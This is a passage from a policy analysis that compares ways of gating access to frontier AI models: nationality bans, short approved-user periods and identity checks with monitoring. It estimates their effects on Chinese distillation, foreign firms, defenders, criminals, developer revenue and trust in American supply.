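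Commey chose his rates to illustrate the argument and says that nobody has measured the real ones. Open-weight models have been measured to lag the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, which suggests that anyone able to use one would wait much less time than he assumes. If adversaries waited six months and defenders eight, release would add only 0.14 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders after a year. Faster substitution reduces the effect of both restricting and releasing a model.

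He also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently. When the substitute is an open-weight model, they all get it on the same day, and whoever can deploy it first has the advantage. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3, which a state agency can buy but a small hospital can't. The hospital can rent K3 from a hosting company, but then it has to send confidential data to an outsider while it is worried about a break-in.

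His policy comparison is less useful here than his account of delay. He weighs controlled access against several ways of publishing the weights, but he does not model the choice the US government faced over Fable 5, which was between general sale by a developer that kept the weights and sale to fewer people. His ranking also depends on his assumptions. Controlled access came out best in 18 per cent of the 2,048 combinations of inputs he tried, but in 8 per cent when he narrowed the ranges and 32 per cent when he widened them.

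### Three designs and a rival lab

The estimates below compare three kinds of gate with general sale of the same model under its ordinary safeguards. A nationality ban excludes foreigners. An approved-user period limits the model to vetted users for up to a few months before general sale. Identity checks let anyone buy access after proving who they are, and the developer monitors what they do.

For Chinese labs, the designs differ mainly in e and r:

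| Design | e | r | Wait if s = 0.15 | Wait if s = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality ban by one developer | 0.2 | 0.03 | 7.0 months | 7.2 months |
| Nationality ban by all leading American developers | 0.6 | 0.10 | 6.9 months | 7.6 months |
| Approved-user period of three months, all developers | 0.5 | 0 | 7.2 months | 7.5 months |
| Identity checks and monitoring, all developers | 0.5 | 0.02 | 7.4 months | 8.0 months |

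The values of e and r are judgements. A ban by one developer stops little distillation because labs move to another developer, as Moonshot did. A ban by all developers stops more, but Chinese labs would still get some answers through borrowed American accounts, and they would take over a large foreign market. Identity checks block almost as many distillers as a total ban, because a ban needs the same checks to work. They also let honest foreign customers stay. During an approved-user period, the labs can still learn from older models, and customers keep the access they already had.

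None of the four designs delays a Chinese lab by more than about a month. Their ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the delays because it rests on one fairly safe assumption, that turning away fewer paying customers provokes less extra effort.

Labs that work for the Chinese state may be harder to stop. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes published methods for distilling without detection, many of them by researchers connected with the military, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These labs could also use espionage. The US can't count on the Chinese government's help either. US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, but AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

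The next three tables give the likely direction of change for each group. High confidence means about an 85 per cent chance that the direction is right, moderate about 70 per cent and low about 60 per cent, and these percentages are also judgements.

### A nationality ban

When one developer bans foreigners, ordinary firms abroad lose little, because other closed American models remain, and most users seem to have stayed with those in June 2026. A ban that covered every leading American developer would be a different matter, and the estimates are for that case:

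| Group | Capability | Use of models without effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs | About the same (low confidence) | No change, since they run their own models (high) |
| Ordinary foreign firms | Falls by several months of progress (high) | Rises a great deal (high) |
| Foreign defenders | Falls (high) | Rises (high) |
| Low-skill criminals | About the same (moderate) | Rises slightly (moderate) |

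Foreign firms would have to use models from elsewhere, and the strongest of those are Chinese and open-weight. The effect on safety would depend on how well the American models' safeguards had worked. On the browser-exploit test, the leading American models scored 76 and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Moving all foreign users to GLM-5.2 would therefore give the would-be attackers among them more help in total if the American safeguards had stopped more than 68 per cent of harmful requests. For Kimi K3, which scored 32, the threshold is 58 per cent. As before, the comparison leaves out attackers who already choose the most helpful model.

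Gomes (2026) expects in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that when a government restricts access without offering a supervised alternative, people will use AI through informal channels, they will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand will move to suppliers outside Western rules. The resale market in China is a good example of the informal channels. There is less evidence that demand moves to other suppliers, because no restriction has yet cut off all the leading American models at once.

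Defenders abroad would be worse off than ordinary firms, because they face attackers who ignore the ban. A ban could exempt them, as the government exempted American organisations two weeks into the June order. But an exemption list drawn up in Washington would probably cover large companies and allied agencies before small foreign hospitals.

Low-skill criminals lose the least from gating, because they already mostly use cheap open models or resold access. Closing the remaining foreign accounts might push a few more of them to models that nobody monitors.

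### A short approved-user period

An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked US agencies to design a voluntary version of this gate. As Compliance Week describes it, developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days with a model. Whether 30 days is enough depends on how fast the recipients can turn access into protection, and Commey has a formula for that:

chance of a head start = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

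Here μ is the rate at which a defender finishes deploying a protection, λ is the adversary's acquisition rate, and τ is the length of the period in years. The result is the chance that the defender finishes before the adversary finds a substitute and before the period ends. Commey assumes that μ is 2.5 a year, so a defender takes nearly five months to finish on average.

| Length of period | Adversary waits 1.05 years | Adversary waits 6 months |
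|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18% | 17% |
| 3 months | 42% | 38% |
| 6 months | 60% | 50% |
| 1 year | 70% | 55% |

A 30-day period gives a typical defender less than a one-in-five chance of patching in time, however slow the adversary is. If defenders worked twice as fast, the chance at 30 days would rise to about a third, nearly double the figure for an adversary who waits six months. Faster patching therefore achieves more than extra secrecy does. It is hard to know how quickly defenders patch now. In July 2026 the White House started Gold Eagle, a clearing house for vulnerabilities found with AI, but the announcement included no figures for repair times.

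The formula understates the value of a gated period that ends with the sale of a hosted service. Commey's gated period ends when the developer publishes the weights, which gives attackers the whole model. If the developer keeps the weights and sells a filtered service, most attackers have to wait for an open-weight model of the same strength, so the defender has those extra months to finish.

| Group | Capability | Use of models without effective safeguards |
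|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs | Falls by a week or two of progress (moderate confidence) | No change (high) |
| Ordinary foreign firms | Falls until general sale, then recovers (high) | About the same (moderate) |
| Defenders on the list | Same access as with general sale, but ahead of attackers (moderate) | About the same (moderate) |
| Defenders not on the list | Falls until general sale (high) | Rises slightly (low) |
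| Low-skill criminals | About the same (moderate) | About the same (moderate) |

Firms are unlikely to rebuild their software around a Chinese model to avoid a wait of a few weeks if they trust the end date. If the wait keeps being extended, customers will treat it as a ban. The list also matters, because a federal agency can test a model in 30 days but can't repair software that volunteers in other countries maintain.

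### Identity checks with monitoring

Identity checks affect distillers and criminals more than ordinary customers. A lab that runs thousands of accounts needs thousands of believable identities, and a reseller who rents out a verified account risks losing it. Interconnects doubts that developers can ever stop distillation completely, because there are so many ways to reach a model, and argues that restricting chips would have far more effect. But identity checks are worth having even if they only reduce distillation, because they prompt so little extra effort by rivals.

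| Group | Capability | Use of models without effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs | Falls by up to about a month of progress (moderate confidence) | No change (high) |
| Ordinary foreign firms | About the same (high) | Rises slightly (low) |
| Defenders | About the same, or rises if checks unlock more help (moderate) | Falls slightly if they do (low) |
| Low-skill criminals | Falls slightly (moderate) | Rises (moderate) |

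Confidence about foreign firms is low because they will weigh the trade-off differently. Some will object to sending identity documents and a record of their questions to an American company, and they can avoid both by running an open-weight model on their own computers. But most already accept similar terms from banks and cloud providers.

Checks could solve the problem that defenders face when safeguards block their work, as happened when Hugging Face investigated a break-in. Commey suggests that developers offer identified incident responders an emergency mode, limited to one case, with tamper-evident records and a review afterwards. Responders could also keep a tested model on their own machines for emergencies. Developers could keep their safeguards for the public in place under either option.

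Gating would make hosted models harder for criminals to use, and some would move to open-weight models, where the developer can't see them. Strict checks could also drive away capable groups such as the Chinese spies of 2025. Quiet monitoring may therefore catch more of these groups than a visible barrier at sign-up, although it also lets them do more before anyone stops them.

### Revenue

American developers fund part of their research with foreign sales, so gating can slow them as well as the companies trying to catch up. Six leading Chinese companies together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Suppose those revenues are 10 and 100, and a full nationality ban costs the two American companies 20. The Chinese companies would gain less than 20 because their models are cheaper. They would gain 2 at a tenth of the American price, and 6 at about the price of Kimi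 K3, which is less than a third of Fable 5's. Their revenue would still rise by 20 to 60 per cent.

If the American companies also had 20 per cent less computing power as a result, their next models would be 1.3 to 1.9 months late by the lag formula. That is longer than the delay any of the three designs causes a Chinese lab. It is an upper limit, because investors pay for much of the American companies' computing power and might cover the loss. However, they might also invest less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* warns that slow government approvals could damage investment that depends on rapid adoption.

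Without a ban, open-weight competition has so far taken less business from American developers than token counts suggest. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that use of both open-weight and closed models grew after R1, and that K3 had no clear economic advantage over rival frontier models once its speed and heavy token use were considered. Most customers who can choose have reasons to keep paying for the best model. A ban removes that choice, even for customers who had never considered switching.

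A developer's support for gating is poor evidence that gating improves safety. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription income, usage data and customers' dependence on the developer whether or not it delays an attacker. Developers can also be biased against gating, since a company that wants its model to become a standard may publish weights too freely while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

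### Trust in American supply

| Design | Developers' revenue | Trust in American supply |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality ban | Falls (high confidence) | Falls, and recovers slowly (high) |
| Short approved-user period | Falls slightly for a few weeks (moderate) | Falls slightly if allies are left off the list (moderate) |
| Identity checks | Falls slightly (low) | About the same (moderate) |

Lost trust is the most likely reason for extra effort to continue after a restriction ends. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the June order exposed every country relying on American models to the risk of being cut off at will, and that some may turn to Chinese models. CEPA thinks the damage will be hard to undo because customers would have to be persuaded again that the United States is a reliable supplier. Both are forecasts, and foreign buyers have barely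 changed their usage so far.

Limited alternatives may keep it that way for a time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a figure that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. A European bank that gives up American models must therefore use Chinese ones, run an open-weight model itself or accept something weaker. Most likely, banks will contract with an American supplier and keep an open-weight model in reserve. That costs the supplier little in a normal year, but each new shutdown would then move far more work away from it than the last.

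Published rules and fixed dates would reduce the damage because customers could plan around them. But notice also gives buyers time to stockpile, as Samsung's rush of memory chips to China before the 2024 deadline showed. A lab with a month's warning could likewise collect a year's supply of a model's answers. A government could prevent most of this by giving established foreign customers notice while developers immediately tighten checks on new and unusual accounts.
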